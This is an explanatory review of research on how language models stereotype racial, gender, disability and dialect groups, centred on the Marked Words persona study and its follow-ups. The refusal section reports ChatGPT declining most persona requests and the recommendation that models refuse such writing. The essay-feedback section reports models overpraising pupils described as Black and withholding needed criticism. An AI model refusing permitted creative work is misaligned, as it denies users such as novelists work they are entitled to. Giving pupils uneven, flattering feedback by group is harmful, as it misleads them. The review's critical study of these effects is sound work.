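GPT-3.5's white personas contained a higher percentage of words from the lexicon's Black list than its Black personas did, which made Cheng and colleagues doubt the lexicon. ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 adapted for conversation, showed the same pattern.

This more likely means that GPT-3.5 often called people tall and athletic, whatever their race, than that it applied stereotypes of Black people mainly to white people. One persona describes a white man as "generally tall and athletic with fair skin and light hair". A table in *Stereotypes, Power, and Subordination*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, shows that the students who supplied the lexicon had also listed "tall" as a stereotype of white men.

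The lexicon also missed much of what was distinctive about the Black personas. In one GPT-4 persona, a Black woman sees "an unspoken strength and resilience" in her eyes and calls her hair a gravity-defying halo and a crown that generations of strong Black women have passed down to her. The students' attributes for Black women in the textbook's table include "loud" and "confident", but not "strong" or "resilient".

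Cheng and colleagues took the anomaly as a reason to do without a lexicon, and it does reveal two faults in using one. First, a word on the list counts as a stereotype of Black people even if the model uses it equally for everyone. Researchers could fix this by comparing how often each listed word occurs in different groups' texts. Second, the list omits words its makers didn't think of. Researchers could easily add "resilient", but they would first have to notice that the models use it especially often, and Marked Words is designed to find such words.

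The argument also weakens the finding that the models stereotype more than people, because that finding depends on the same lexicon. If "tall" and "athletic" can raise the score of white personas above that of Black ones, they can also raise the models' scores above those of people who wrote less about bodies. Marked Words doesn't resolve this, since Cheng and colleagues used it to compare groups within each model, not models with people.

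### The words for each group

The table lists the words that passed the statistical test for four intersectional groups, leaving out pronouns and words that only repeat the group's name or gender.

| Group | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | beautiful, strength, african, braids, natural, beauty, curls, coily, gravity, resilience, grace, crown, ebony, prints, twists, coils | beautiful, resilient, strength |
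| Asian women | petite, almondshaped, delicate, silky, frame, golden | petite, almondshaped |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, abaya, modest, long, colorful, adorned, headscarf, intricate, flowing, modesty, beautiful, patterns, covered | hijab, abaya, modest, long, colorful, adorned |
| Latina women | vibrant, cascades, beautiful, indigenous, down, curves, curvaceous, rhythm | vibrant |

The lists for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share only a few words per group, but the shared words are the least likely to have made the lists by chance. "Resilience" and "resilient" count as different words, so the two lists for Black women are more similar than they look in the table. "Beautiful" is on three of GPT-4's four lists and seems to be a word the model uses for women in general.

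Many of the words describe appearance. Cheng and colleagues argue that "petite", "colorful" and "curvy" only have meaning against a white norm, while the words for white people, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde", are more objective. This distinction is hard to maintain, because "fair" is as comparative as "petite", and so is "tall", which distinguishes the personas of men. They are more convincing about Asian women, whom Western media have often portrayed as exotic, submissive and hypersexual. The personas combine delicate looks with a quiet manner, as with one of GPT-4's Asian women, who moves through life "without drawing unnecessary attention".

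Other words, about heritage, distinguish several of the non-white groups from white people: "culture", "heritage", "traditional" and "proud". Middle Eastern personas mention faith and headscarves unusually often, which the researchers connect to the long-criticised assumption that all Middle Eastern people are devout Muslims. GPT-4's list also includes "desert", "sands" and "marketplace". Cheng and colleagues relate such words to Orientalism, the literary scholar Edward Said's term for Western portrayals of the East as exotic and fundamentally different.

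When prompted to describe white men, the models wrote about things other than race and gender, even though the prompts mentioned nothing else. The bare prompts therefore don't explain the focus on race and gender in the other descriptions. For example, text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, described a white man who works in an office, plays tennis and has two kids, but an Asian woman who comes from "a land of rice fields, tea plantations and pagodas".

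Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models essentialise marked groups. GPT-4's full word list for white people contains some support for this that they don't discuss. Besides words for hair and eyes, it includes "or", "could", "might", "can" and "vary". GPT-4 seems to have written more often of white people than of other groups that they might look one way or another, for example that their eyes could be blue or green. Someone would need to read the sentences to confirm this, but such hedging would be fairly direct evidence that the model presents white people as more varied than other groups.

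### The strong Black woman and tropicalism

Two of the readings concern stereotypes that other scholars had already described at length. The first is the "strong Black woman", who can endure anything and looks after everyone else. "Resilient" and "resilience" appeared mainly in personas of Black women and, less often, of other women of colour. In one GPT-3.5 persona, the woman says she comes from "a long line of warrior women" and has kept going despite many struggles.

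According to W. W. Norton, historians believe that the idea arose as a way to cope with the violence of slavery and that mothers passed it on to their daughters. Many Black women who embrace the idea take pride in it. But it also emphasises self-sacrifice. Researchers have linked it to depression, obesity and cardiovascular disease, perhaps because women who believe they must be strong are less willing to seek help. Cheng and colleagues cite similar studies of distress and suicidal behaviour, and add that praising people for their resilience can make the conditions they endure seem normal.

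These studies concern women who hold the belief themselves. They show that the stereotype exists and is associated with poor health, though not necessarily that it causes poor health. The experiment did not test whether reading a model's personas strengthens the belief. The case for harm therefore also depends on the assumption that text from models spreads or reinforces stereotypes much as other media do.

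The second reading concerns tropicalism, which uses brown skin, bright colours and rhythmic music to portray Latin Americans as alike and hypersexual. GPT-4's words for Latina women, such as "vibrant", "rhythm" and "curvaceous", fit this portrayal well. The evidence for GPT-3.5 is weaker because only "vibrant" passed the statistical test. The other words that Cheng and colleagues cite, including "spicy" and "passionate", come from the classifier.

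### Are the readings right?

Cheng and colleagues interpreted the words themselves, without raters, using their knowledge of the literature on race and gender and citing other scholars' work for each reading. This helps them recognise stereotypes that most readers would miss. But the literature on stereotypes is large, and researchers who expect to find stereotypes can probably find a source that connects almost any word to one.

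The lists made by Ghavami and Peplau's students provide a partial check, because the students wrote them a decade earlier and for another purpose. They described Latina women as curvy, Middle Eastern women as religious and covered, and Asian women as quiet and shy, all of which resembles the personas. "Petite" matches less well, since the textbook's table lists it for white women and lists "short" for Asian women. The table also lacks the strong Black woman, which is among the best-documented stereotypes, so a word's absence from the students' lists isn't strong evidence against a reading.

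The students' answers also support treating white people as the default. When students described women or men without being told a race, their descriptions most resembled students' descriptions of white women and white men.

### Stereotypes without unkind words

Cheng and colleagues used the program VADER to measure how favourable the texts were. VADER adds up scores for the pleasant and unpleasant words in a text and scales the total to between −1 and 1. The personas averaged 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5. None of the distinguishing words in the paper's main table had a negative score.

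The distinguishing words themselves averaged only 0.05. Since none scored below zero, most must be neutral or nearly so, as one would expect of "hijab" or "curls". The personas as a whole are very positive, but the words that set the groups apart mix plain description with mild praise. The difference matters little to Cheng and colleagues' argument, because a program that searches for insults would miss both kinds of word. However, the term "positive stereotype" fits "strength" and "grace" better than it fits "headscarf" or "almondshaped".

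The researchers suspect that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias caused the favourable tone. In a rubric OpenAI published for people rating its models' answers, the criterion closest to stereotyping was "Denigrates a protected class". A rater applying it would mark down a persona that called Black women aggressive but would have no reason to mark down one that called them resilient. Training on such ratings could therefore remove hostile stereotypes and leave flattering ones.

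The models might also have learned the tone from their training texts, since Americans' ethnic stereotypes had become less negative over the twentieth century. Cheng and colleagues point out that the published rubric was for different versions of the models than the ones they tested, and that OpenAI did not disclose enough for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. They did show that the tone depends on the request, since the descriptions became negative when they asked for a person "that you dislike".

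### Repeating a stereotype by denying it

Some of the distinguishing words contradict a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a distinguishing word for women but not for men, and "leader" and "powerful" were distinguishing words only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues argue that such words can still reinforce the stereotypes.

The argument is based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant. If a host introduces three guests by their professions and the fourth as "very honest", people will wonder why the host mentioned honesty. Similarly, if a model describes women as independent but doesn't describe men that way, readers may infer that independence can be assumed in men but not in women.

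The argument fits the idea of markedness, since the trait is assumed for the default group and has to be stated for the other. But it depends on the word being absent from descriptions of the default group, and a list of distinguishing words can't show that, because a word can be missing from the list for men and still occur in many of their personas. Cheng and colleagues write that only nonbinary personas use words like "authentic", yet in a GPT-3.5 persona in their appendix, a white man calls himself "honest and authentic". They also say that "independent" is especially characteristic of Middle Eastern women, but for that group the word comes from the classifier and did not pass the statistical test.

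The psychologists Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman tested a related effect on adults, using statements such as "girls are as good as boys at math" (Stanford News, 2018). The sentence asserts equality, but most readers associated natural talent with boys, the group named second, because English speakers tend to put the standard of comparison there. A statement meant to correct a stereotype can therefore convey it.

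The effect is not inevitable, however. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe four later experiments in which readers said what part of a report on maths achievement had most influenced them. The effect was weaker among the 70% who pointed to such statements than among the other 30%, possibly because people who notice a comparison can discount it. The sentences in these experiments also named both groups, whereas a persona of an independent woman doesn't mention men, and a user who asks for one persona never sees the others. A reader would have to see many personas, or already know the stereotype, to draw the inference that Cheng and colleagues describe.

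If the argument is correct, removing "independent" from descriptions of women would be a poor solution, because the problem is the difference in how often the model uses the word for women and men, not the word itself. A model that called women and men independent equally often would give readers no reason to treat independence as remarkable in either group.

### Stories

Users rarely need a description of an imagined person, but many ask models for fiction. Cheng and colleagues therefore generated 30 stories about each of the 15 groups (450 stories) and ran Marked Words on them. They report that the significant words included "martial arts" for Asian characters, and "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" for marked groups, especially women of colour. Apart from explicit labels, they report only neutral significant words, such as "town" and "shop", for white people and men.

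Their full lists support this only in part. Many of the significant words are names, such as Mei, Juan and Fatima. "Worked", "hard" and "determined" are significant for Latine characters, and "dreams" and "independent" for women. But for Black women the list consists of "her", "she", "black" and the name Sheila, with no sign of resilience. For white characters it consists of "white", "John" and "Megan". Only the classifier picked out "town", "shop" is missing, and "martial" is on the list for men.

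The example stories are better evidence of stereotyping than the word lists. In one, a white man named Jack saves up and travels the world. In another, a Black woman named Delilah overcomes prejudice at a media company and wins a promotion that usually goes to white men. In a third, an Asian woman named Li Hua has to keep proving herself as an engineer in a white, male-dominated industry. Jack has also "worked hard all his life" and discovers a strength he didn't know he had, so the wording of his story overlaps with theirs. The main difference is in the plots, where race is the obstacle the women have to overcome but plays no part in what happens to Jack. A method that counts words can easily miss this difference, and three published examples are too few to show how common it is.

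### Refusals and limits

ChatGPT often refused to write personas, on the grounds that describing people by race promotes stereotyping. It refused all the requests made with two of the six prompts, and 77% and 67% of those made with two others. It refused none made with the remaining two, which asked it to portray a person without stating the person's race or gender. Yet Cheng and colleagues concede that one of these, the prompt from Kambhatla and colleagues, "arguably encourages the generation of stereotypes".

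When ChatGPT had to suggest whiteness without naming it, it drew on a recognisable type, as it did for other groups. The words that distinguished its white personas included "golf", "fishing", "camping", "finance", "midwest", "middleclass" and "privilege". These results complicate the claim that models describe white people neutrally.

Cheng and colleagues recommend that models refuse to write personas that they can't produce without stereotypes. Refusing every such request would also turn away a novelist who wants help with a character. ChatGPT's behaviour can also depend heavily on how a request is worded.

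The study covers only OpenAI's models because the others the researchers tried, including OPT and BLOOM, could not write a coherent description of one person. It is also limited to English prompts, American stereotypes, five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. The researchers warn that sorting people into these categories may make the categories seem more natural than they are.

Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to decide in advance which groups were unmarked, and that every prompt named the person's group. The second limit matters for the link with linguistics because Waugh observed that American writers mention race mostly when a person isn't white. The prompts mention race for everyone, so the experiment can show how the models write about white people when asked to, but not whether they would leave a character's whiteness unstated if the prompt didn't specify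 race.

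## Does the pattern hold for newer models, other prompts and other groups?

The main objection to Cheng and colleagues' study concerns its prompts. A prompt to imagine and describe an Asian woman gives only her race and gender, and a cooperative writer will assume that those are the things to write about. On this view, the marking comes from the prompt, and the personas show how models follow instructions rather than what they assume about Asian women.

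The personas of white men, which were mostly about other things, are a partial answer, but they don't show how much of the effect depends on the label. To measure that, researchers have to keep the group the same and change the wording.

### Names and interviews instead of labels

Lutz and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on five open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of OLMo 2 (32B and 7B), and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The "B" stands for billions of parameters.

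The prompts conveyed the person's group with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), with categories like those on a form ("a person of race 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), or with only a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). To set up the role, the researchers told the model to be the person, told it to think of the person, or gave it an interview to continue in which the person had already stated a name or answered questions about race and gender. Combining the three options for each gives nine types of prompt. Of the 47 earlier papers the researchers surveyed, most used labels and direct instructions, while only four used names and four used interviews.

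Each of the five models wrote self-descriptions and short social media bios for 15 groups, nearly the same ones as in Cheng and colleagues' study. GPT-4 had used many of their marked words two years earlier. "Petite", "almondshaped", "delicate" and "golden" distinguished Asian women, "vibrant" Hispanic women, and "strength", "resilience" and "resilient" Black women. None of the five models comes from OpenAI, so the pattern is not limited to that company's models.

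Some details changed. "Resilience" was also among the ten most frequent marked words for Black men and Black nonbinary people, so these models seem to associate resilience with Black people in general, not just Black women. For Middle Eastern women, the top ten included "faith" and "tradition" but no words for headscarves. They also included "independent", which had not passed the statistical test for that group in GPT-3.5's personas. The words for White men included "outdoor", "computer", "beer" and "honesty", which suggest a recognisable type but are unrelated to ancestry.

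Lutz and colleagues examined how prompt wording affected four themes: resilience in Black personas, heritage and culture in all non-white ones, religion in Middle Eastern ones, and gender identity in nonbinary ones. They measured the share of self-descriptions that contained words from each theme. The share was lower when prompts used names instead of labels, and when they used an interview format instead of direct instructions. Both effects were statistically significant for every theme in all five models.

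The researchers also measured how unevenly the marked words were spread across the 15 groups, using the standard deviation of the groups' word counts. For self-descriptions, their regression implies that names reduced this unevenness by 41–57%, depending on the model, and interviews by 37–40%. By this measure, the objection is about half right, since a good part of the marking depends on the label but much of it remains when the prompt gives only a name such as "Ms. Garcia".

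One reason to be careful with these reductions is that a surname may produce fewer stereotypes simply because the model doesn't connect it with the intended group. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Such a description is unlikely to mention resilience, but it doesn't show that the model would describe Black Americans any differently.

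The other reason is that interviews more often made two of the models drop the role and answer as an AI. Gemma did so in every response for some combinations of prompt and group. Lutz and colleagues excluded these answers, which left less text and made it harder for words to pass the test. That can't explain the whole result, because the other three models dropped the role in at most 2.4% of cases and also produced fewer marked words in interviews.

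A survey task offers some evidence that interview prompts do more than obscure the group a model is asked to portray. The researchers had the models answer 100 opinion questions as members of eight groups and measured the distance between their answers and those of real Americans. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. For OLMo 2 7B, the best model, prompts with labels gave a distance of 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 in an interview. If the interview had only obscured the group, the distance should have increased. Names brought no such improvement, which fits the suspicion that names convey less about the group than labels do.

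Even with the better prompts, a classifier told the groups apart with accuracies generally above 90%, though, as with Cheng and colleagues' classifier, that may be little better than always answering "no". When prompts used group labels, the models sometimes described Hispanic personas in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. This was rare for other groups and almost never happened when prompts used names instead of labels.

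Larger models did not produce fewer marked words. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced the most, and OLMo 2 7B was among the models that produced the fewest.

### The same essay from a different pupil

A persona prompt requires the model to describe someone. Tan and colleagues removed that requirement by asking for comments on school essays. They used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars that resembles a face. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on each essay several times. The prompts for each essay differed only in a sentence about the pupil, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino."

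The table lists some words that became more or less common. For each description, the last column shows how much the 20 most distinctive words rose as a share of the text, compared with comments on the same essays when the prompt didn't describe the pupil.

| Pupil described as | Compared with | More common | Less common | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | white | great, powerful, experience, systemic, stereotype | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 180% |
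| Hispanic | white | English, vocabulary, family, cultural, background | evidence, argument, reasoning, error | 118% |
| Asian | white | culture, respect, academic, polished, mindful | evidence, claim, vague, confusing | 59% |
| female | male | love, feel, empathy, wonderful, we | specific, explain, data, claim | 9% |
| having a learning disability | no description | try, great, let's, easier, simpler | reasoning, analysis, argument, vague | 102% |
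| learning English | no description | spelling, vocabulary, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, claim, reasoning | 78% |
| unmotivated | motivated | let's, great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, academic, nuanced | 74% |
| low-achieving | high-achieving | should, spelling, error, unclear | potential, compelling, nuanced, depth | 22% |

The rises are partly circular, because Tan and colleagues chose the words for being more common in those same comments, so the words themselves are more informative. Seven of the 19 words listed for Hispanic pupils, including "English", "verb" and "vocabulary", are also on the list for pupils learning English, although the prompt included no information about the Hispanic pupils' command of the language. GPT-4o advised a pupil described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 suggested that a female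 pupil write about how community service could help "girls like us".

When the prompt called a pupil Black, the models' comments contained more words like "excellent" and "powerful" and fewer about claims and evidence, which are what a persuasive essay most needs. Pupils would probably notice the praise more than the missing criticism. Earlier research found that teachers, especially white ones, also overpraised minority pupils and held back criticism for fear of seeming racist. The models did not treat every disadvantaged group this way. They corrected pupils described as low-achieving in a disapproving tone, but encouraged pupils described as high-achieving to explore and expand, even though the essay was the same.

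The study also separates the effect of mentioning race from the effect of naming a particular race. The share of words typical of comments to Black pupils rose by 34% when the prompt called the pupil white and by 180% when it called the pupil Black, so most of the shift comes from which race the prompt names. These figures probably understate the effect of mentioning race at all, because the word list contains only words that separate the two labels.

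The objection about prompts still partly applies here. The instructions asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then stated the pupil's race, so a model could infer that race was relevant to those needs. A teacher who mentions that a pupil is learning English presumably wants different comments. But the models also responded to being told that a pupil was Asian, and it's much harder to say what a teacher would want them to do with that information.

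Tan and colleagues did not test whether pupils learned less from the altered comments.

### Disability

Cheng and colleagues named the default group in every prompt, but Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, left it unnamed, which is closer to the original idea of an unmarked category. They asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts either as "a person" or as a person with a disability. The disability prompts mentioned disability in general or one of five conditions (autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression). Each model wrote 360 posts of each kind, and the researchers compared the words with the log-odds test that Marked Words uses.

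The models associated careers and entertainment disproportionately with people whose disability status the prompt didn't specify. The study's design biases this comparison somewhat, because one in six prompts about disabled people asked about experiences related to the disability, which left less room for other topics.

The researchers also collected 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit forums. By VADER's word scores, 53% of these posts were negative overall, while at least 96% of each model's posts were positive. A program trained to detect signs of depression found them in 47% of the Reddit posts but in none of GPT-4o mini's, even when the model wrote as a person with depression. Words that distinguished the models' posts included "community", "journey", "inclusion" and "grateful", while the Reddit posts contained more of "job", "pain", "doctor" and "unemployed".

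This gap is too large to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. People often turn to such forums when something has gone wrong, and one of the six was about depression. The models were told to introduce themselves, which encourages cheerfulness. Bombieri and colleagues collected no posts from Reddit users without disabilities, so the comparison can't separate optimism specific to disability from optimism the models would show when writing as anyone.

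*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from people who know the group well. The study used Persona-L, a web application that lets designers create an imagined person with Down syndrome and chat with them. A language model writes the replies, drawing on a collection of published accounts.

Unlike Marked Words, their method relied on labelled examples. Three annotators labelled 30 sentences as stereotyped or neutral, GPT-4 generated 500 more from these, and the researchers added them to an existing collection of sentences about gender and professions. They then trained three classifiers to vote on each sentence that Persona-L produced. For stereotypes about Down syndrome, the combined detector reached an F1 score of 99%, a measure that reflects both how many stereotypes it catches and how many of the sentences it flags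 are stereotypes. But only 34 test sentences belonged to that category, and most of them probably resembled the training sentences, since GPT-4 had generated them from the same small set. In the application, the detector flagged some sentences that looked neutral.

Ten relatives, teachers and therapists of people with Down syndrome then assessed the personas. They found much of the content accurate, including the references to visual schedules and checklists, but many objected to the tone. One said that "everything has an exclamation point", and others said there was no sign of frustration, sadness or bad days. They recognised this as the stereotype that people with Down syndrome are always happy.

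A detector that judges one sentence at a time will miss a tone like this. A comparison of many personas might find it, if the researchers also had cheerful personas of other people to compare them with. The interviews are informative, but the researchers interviewed nobody with Down syndrome, and some participants generalised from the few people they knew. One considered customer service too demanding for most people with the condition, and another said that teamwork was never a strength in the children she had worked with. These judgements could be realistic or could themselves be stereotypes.

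### Shopping lists and German dialects

Marked Words doesn't always find distinctive words for a group. In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for members of each of 15 groups. The distinctive words included "hair", "oil" and "beard" for Black people, "facial", "tea" and "rice" for Asian people, and "headphones" and "smartwatch" for White people. No word passed the test for Latino people.

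Xu and colleagues suggest that the model may lack a specific bias about Latino people or may have seen too little text about them. A simpler possibility is that the researchers collected too little text. They had only 15 responses per group, 225 in all, and applied the test to the names of the products. The small sample also makes the positive results fragile. "Rice" had a z-score of 2.003, barely above the cutoff of 1.96, and the researchers don't mention correcting for testing many words. Their table lists no significant words for women, but their text says men had none, so it is unclear which group had the null result. The prompt also asked why the person would need each product, which comes close to asking for a reason connected with the group.

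Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, including GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in these studies. They presented each model with two writers, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect such as Bavarian. Some prompts named the dialect, while others only showed a passage in it next to the same passage in standard German, so the model had to recognise the dialect.

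The models either assigned adjectives to the writers or wrote a short profile of each and then decided, for example, which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. Bui and colleagues scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always followed the stereotype. On adjectives about education, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 when the dialect was named and 1.0 when it was given only the passages. The scores measure how consistent the preference was rather than how strong, because a model that must choose between two writers can score 1 with only a slight preference, as long as it follows the stereotype every time.

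The researchers ran Marked Words on the models' free-form profiles. In the task about education, "professor", "researcher" and "academic" distinguished the profiles of standard German writers in most models. The words for dialect writers were mainly "dialect" and "linguist". Linguists are educated, so these words don't support the stereotype of dialect writers as uneducated, which the models followed in their decisions. The words do look like marking, since the models built a dialect writer's career around the dialect.

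Although the passages were German, the instructions were in English, so the study provides little evidence about what models write in German. Le Jeune and colleagues covered ten languages, but they used a different method.

### What the label changes

The themes have recurred more consistently than the individual words. Resilience and heritage appeared in text from several companies' models, and the flattering tone extends to descriptions of disabled people. Hardship also recurs for groups that Cheng and colleagues did not study. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), which ranked words by a related odds ratio, found that all the models it tested often used words about struggle to describe bisexuals and lesbians as well as nonbinary people.

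The size of the effect depends much more on the wording. When Tan and colleagues replaced descriptions of the pupils with names such as Lakisha and Juan, the comments changed in some of the same ways, but the changes were smaller and less consistent. Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern for surnames. Wording also mattered in the dialect study, where naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in 88% of the decision-task comparisons in which the two kinds of prompt differed significantly.

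Models can stereotype people even when a prompt doesn't label them. The dialect passages alone still led to heavily stereotyped decisions. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain this, because standard German with random errors generally produced less bias. The passages may have had a strong effect and the names a weak one because a paragraph of Bavarian identifies its writer's background far more reliably than the surname Jeanbaptiste identifies a Black American.

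Removing the group label from a prompt can even increase bias. Bui and colleagues cite earlier work on African American English in which models showed little bias when the prompt mentioned race but considerable prejudice when it contained only the dialect. Developers have probably trained models to be more careful with the word "Black" than with "Bavarian". If so, a study that uses only labels will underestimate the stereotypes about some groups and overestimate those about others.

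## Can the default group be discovered instead of assumed?

Before running Marked Words, a researcher has to decide which group is unmarked. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that any socially powerful group could be the default. They chose white people and men because earlier research had found both groups unmarked in web text, which English-language models learn from. That choice is sensible for American stereotypes, but less so for stories written in Japanese or stories about nurses.

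With only two groups, such as men and women, a wrong choice of default does little damage. The z-scores change sign, and the researcher reads the list for men instead of the list for women. With three or more groups, the choice can decide whether a word appears on a group's list. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about each of three groups, and "tea" occurs 30 times in the texts about Asian people, 25 times in those about Middle Eastern people and 5 times in those about white people. With a prior of 10,000 words that contains "tea" 10 times, the word's z-score for Middle Eastern people is 2.7 against white people, which is high enough to put it on their list. Against Asian people it is −0.6, so a researcher in Seoul who took Asian people as the default would not see the word on the Middle Eastern list.

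Defaults seem to vary between places. In *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes*, Phills, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked more than 5,000 people in over 40 regions how they felt about various groups and about the men and women in each. On a scale from 0 to 100, politicians averaged 35, male politicians also 35, and female politicians 52, which suggests that most people had men in mind when they rated politicians. Statistically, attitudes to politicians also followed attitudes to male politicians more closely than attitudes to female politicians. This pattern did not appear in the United States, and it was reversed among the 53 Chinese participants. Attitudes to white people followed attitudes to white women more closely than attitudes to white men.

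The effects were small, and the participants were mostly young women. Attitudes are also an indirect measure, since someone can like two groups equally without taking one to stand for the other. A researcher therefore can't use the survey to choose a default for China, but it is a good reason to check the American default before using it there.

### Which group "people" resembles

If men are the default, writers should use words like "person" in much the same contexts as words for men. April Bailey, Adina Williams and Andrei Cimpian tested this in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, using embeddings computed from 630 billion words of mostly English web text. They compared 30 words for people in general, such as "individual" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by 0.017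 in cosine similarity. The standardised effect size was 0.47, which is medium by the usual convention. The stereotype that links men with science and women with the arts has an effect size of 1.24 in similar data.

The result held when the researchers removed words such as "he", which some writers use for a person of unknown gender. It also held in a collection of biomedical texts. Words for men were not significantly more frequent than words for women in the web text, so the result doesn't simply reflect how often people write about men.

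Bailey and colleagues found a second sign of a default. Words for women were closer to traits people consider typical of women than to those considered typical of men, while words for men were about equally close to both. Web text therefore seems to associate men with the full range of human traits and women more closely with a particular set.

A later study, *Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024), added race and found that "person" also leans towards white people. The lean towards men was stronger for Hispanic and white people than for Asian people. A researcher who picks the default gender and the default race separately could miss this kind of interaction.

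A program could repeat the test in any language with enough text. Bailey and colleagues leave open whether the bias is stronger in languages like Spanish, whose grammar gives more words a gender. But the test yields one answer for a whole collection of text, while the default may differ between voters and schoolteachers, as it did for Miller and colleagues' participants. That answer also describes the web as it was in 2017, and a chatbot's developers may since have trained it to write differently.

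### Which faces get a label

Word embeddings can't show when a writer has left out someone's race, because the text doesn't reveal it. Photographs avoid this problem. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They used a collection of 86,744 pictures of people, sorted by race or ethnicity, gender and age, and balanced the groups before comparing them. For each picture, they checked whether "a photo of a person" scored higher than every caption that named a race or ethnicity.

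When the competing captions named a race, the plain caption won for 47.9% of white people, but for less than 17% of Middle Eastern people and less than 6% of each of the other five groups. When they named a gender, it won for 26.7% of males and 15.2% of females. When they gave an age, it won for more than half of people in their thirties and forties, but for less than 1% of children under ten and 6.7% of people over 70.

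The researchers didn't have to name a default to run this test, and they found that being an adult who is not yet old is also a default, one that Cheng and colleagues' prompts don't cover. The results also show that being unmarked is a matter of degree, since even white people got a racial caption slightly more often than not, and most males got a gendered one.

The percentages depend on the pictures. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared only two captions at a time and used three sets of images. "A photo of a person" beat "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces. (Confusingly, the paper calls a group "highly marked" when the plain caption wins, which is the reverse of the usual sense.)

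The internet captions that CLIP learned from probably explain the result. If people seldom write "white" under a picture of a white girl, the model gets few examples that connect the word with her face.

### Leaving the obvious unsaid

Linguists and computer scientists call this habit reporting bias. Most bananas are yellow, but "green banana" tends to be more frequent in English text than "yellow banana" because nobody needs to be told that a banana is yellow. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, applied the idea to descriptions of people. They give the example of two photographs of girls in pink dresses, one captioned with the phrase "a little girl" and the other with "an Asian girl".

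They first looked at 20 billion words of online news. "Black" came before "woman" 1.6% of the time, "white" 0.48% and "Asian" 0.13%. White Americans outnumber Asian Americans by about ten to one, so if the news covered both groups in proportion to their numbers, it would mention race almost three times as often for an Asian woman as for a white one, even though the raw figures make Asian women look less marked. For men, the same adjustment gives "Asian" no higher a rate than "white". We therefore can't infer much about the default from label counts unless we also know how many people of each group the texts describe.

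MARB, the Marked Attribute and Reporting Bias dataset, tests whether language models reproduce the habit. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez took 28,500 sentences from a large collection of web text, 9,500 each containing "a person", "a woman" and "a man". They then made 940,500 altered copies by adding descriptions, so that "I was talking to a woman" became "I was talking to a trans woman". The descriptions cover race, disability and queerness, and some are for default groups, such as "white", "straight" and "without a disability".

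To compare an altered sentence with its original, they used perplexity, which is lower the more probable a model finds the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(W)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i}\log P(W_i\mid W_{<i})\right)$$

Here $W$ is the sentence, $|W|$ is its length in words or pieces of words, and each probability is for the next piece given the ones before it. For models that fill in gaps instead of continuing a text, the researchers used the probability of each piece given all the others. They then computed an effect size for each description. It is 1 if adding the description raised the perplexity of every sentence, 0 if it had no consistent effect, and −1 if it always lowered the perplexity.

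If models, like people, usually leave the default group unnamed, descriptions that name it should have the highest scores. The table gives the scores for race in three gap-filling models, averaged over sentences about persons, women and men.

| Added word | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| black | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

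Contrary to what markedness predicts, "white" is among the most expected words, and a program that treated the highest-scoring group as the default would pick Hispanic Americans. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that online discussion of race centres on the United States and often treats race as a matter of black and white, which would make both words expected. Scores also depend on capitalisation in RoBERTa, where "Black" scored 0.89 and "black" 0.72, a far bigger gap than the one between "black" and "white".

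The researchers used the queerness descriptions on three models that continue text: Mistral 7B, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and Gemma 7B. In Mistral, "allosexual", which means not asexual, scored 1.00 and "asexual" 0.74, as the theory predicts. In Llama, the order was reversed, with "allosexual" at 0.78 and "asexual" at 0.96. "Cisgender", meaning not transgender, scored slightly lower than "transgender" in all three models, although it describes the default group. For sentences about men, Mistral's score for "gay" (0.95) fell between those for "heterosexual" (0.89) and "straight" (0.98), so whether gay men count as marked depends on which of those two words is used for comparison. Most scores for Llama and Gemma were above 0.95, which leaves little room for differences.

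One problem is that perplexity also reflects how common a word is and how a model splits it into pieces. "Allosexual," for example, is a rare word regardless of whom it describes. The researchers also warn that adding words makes a sentence longer, which affects perplexity.

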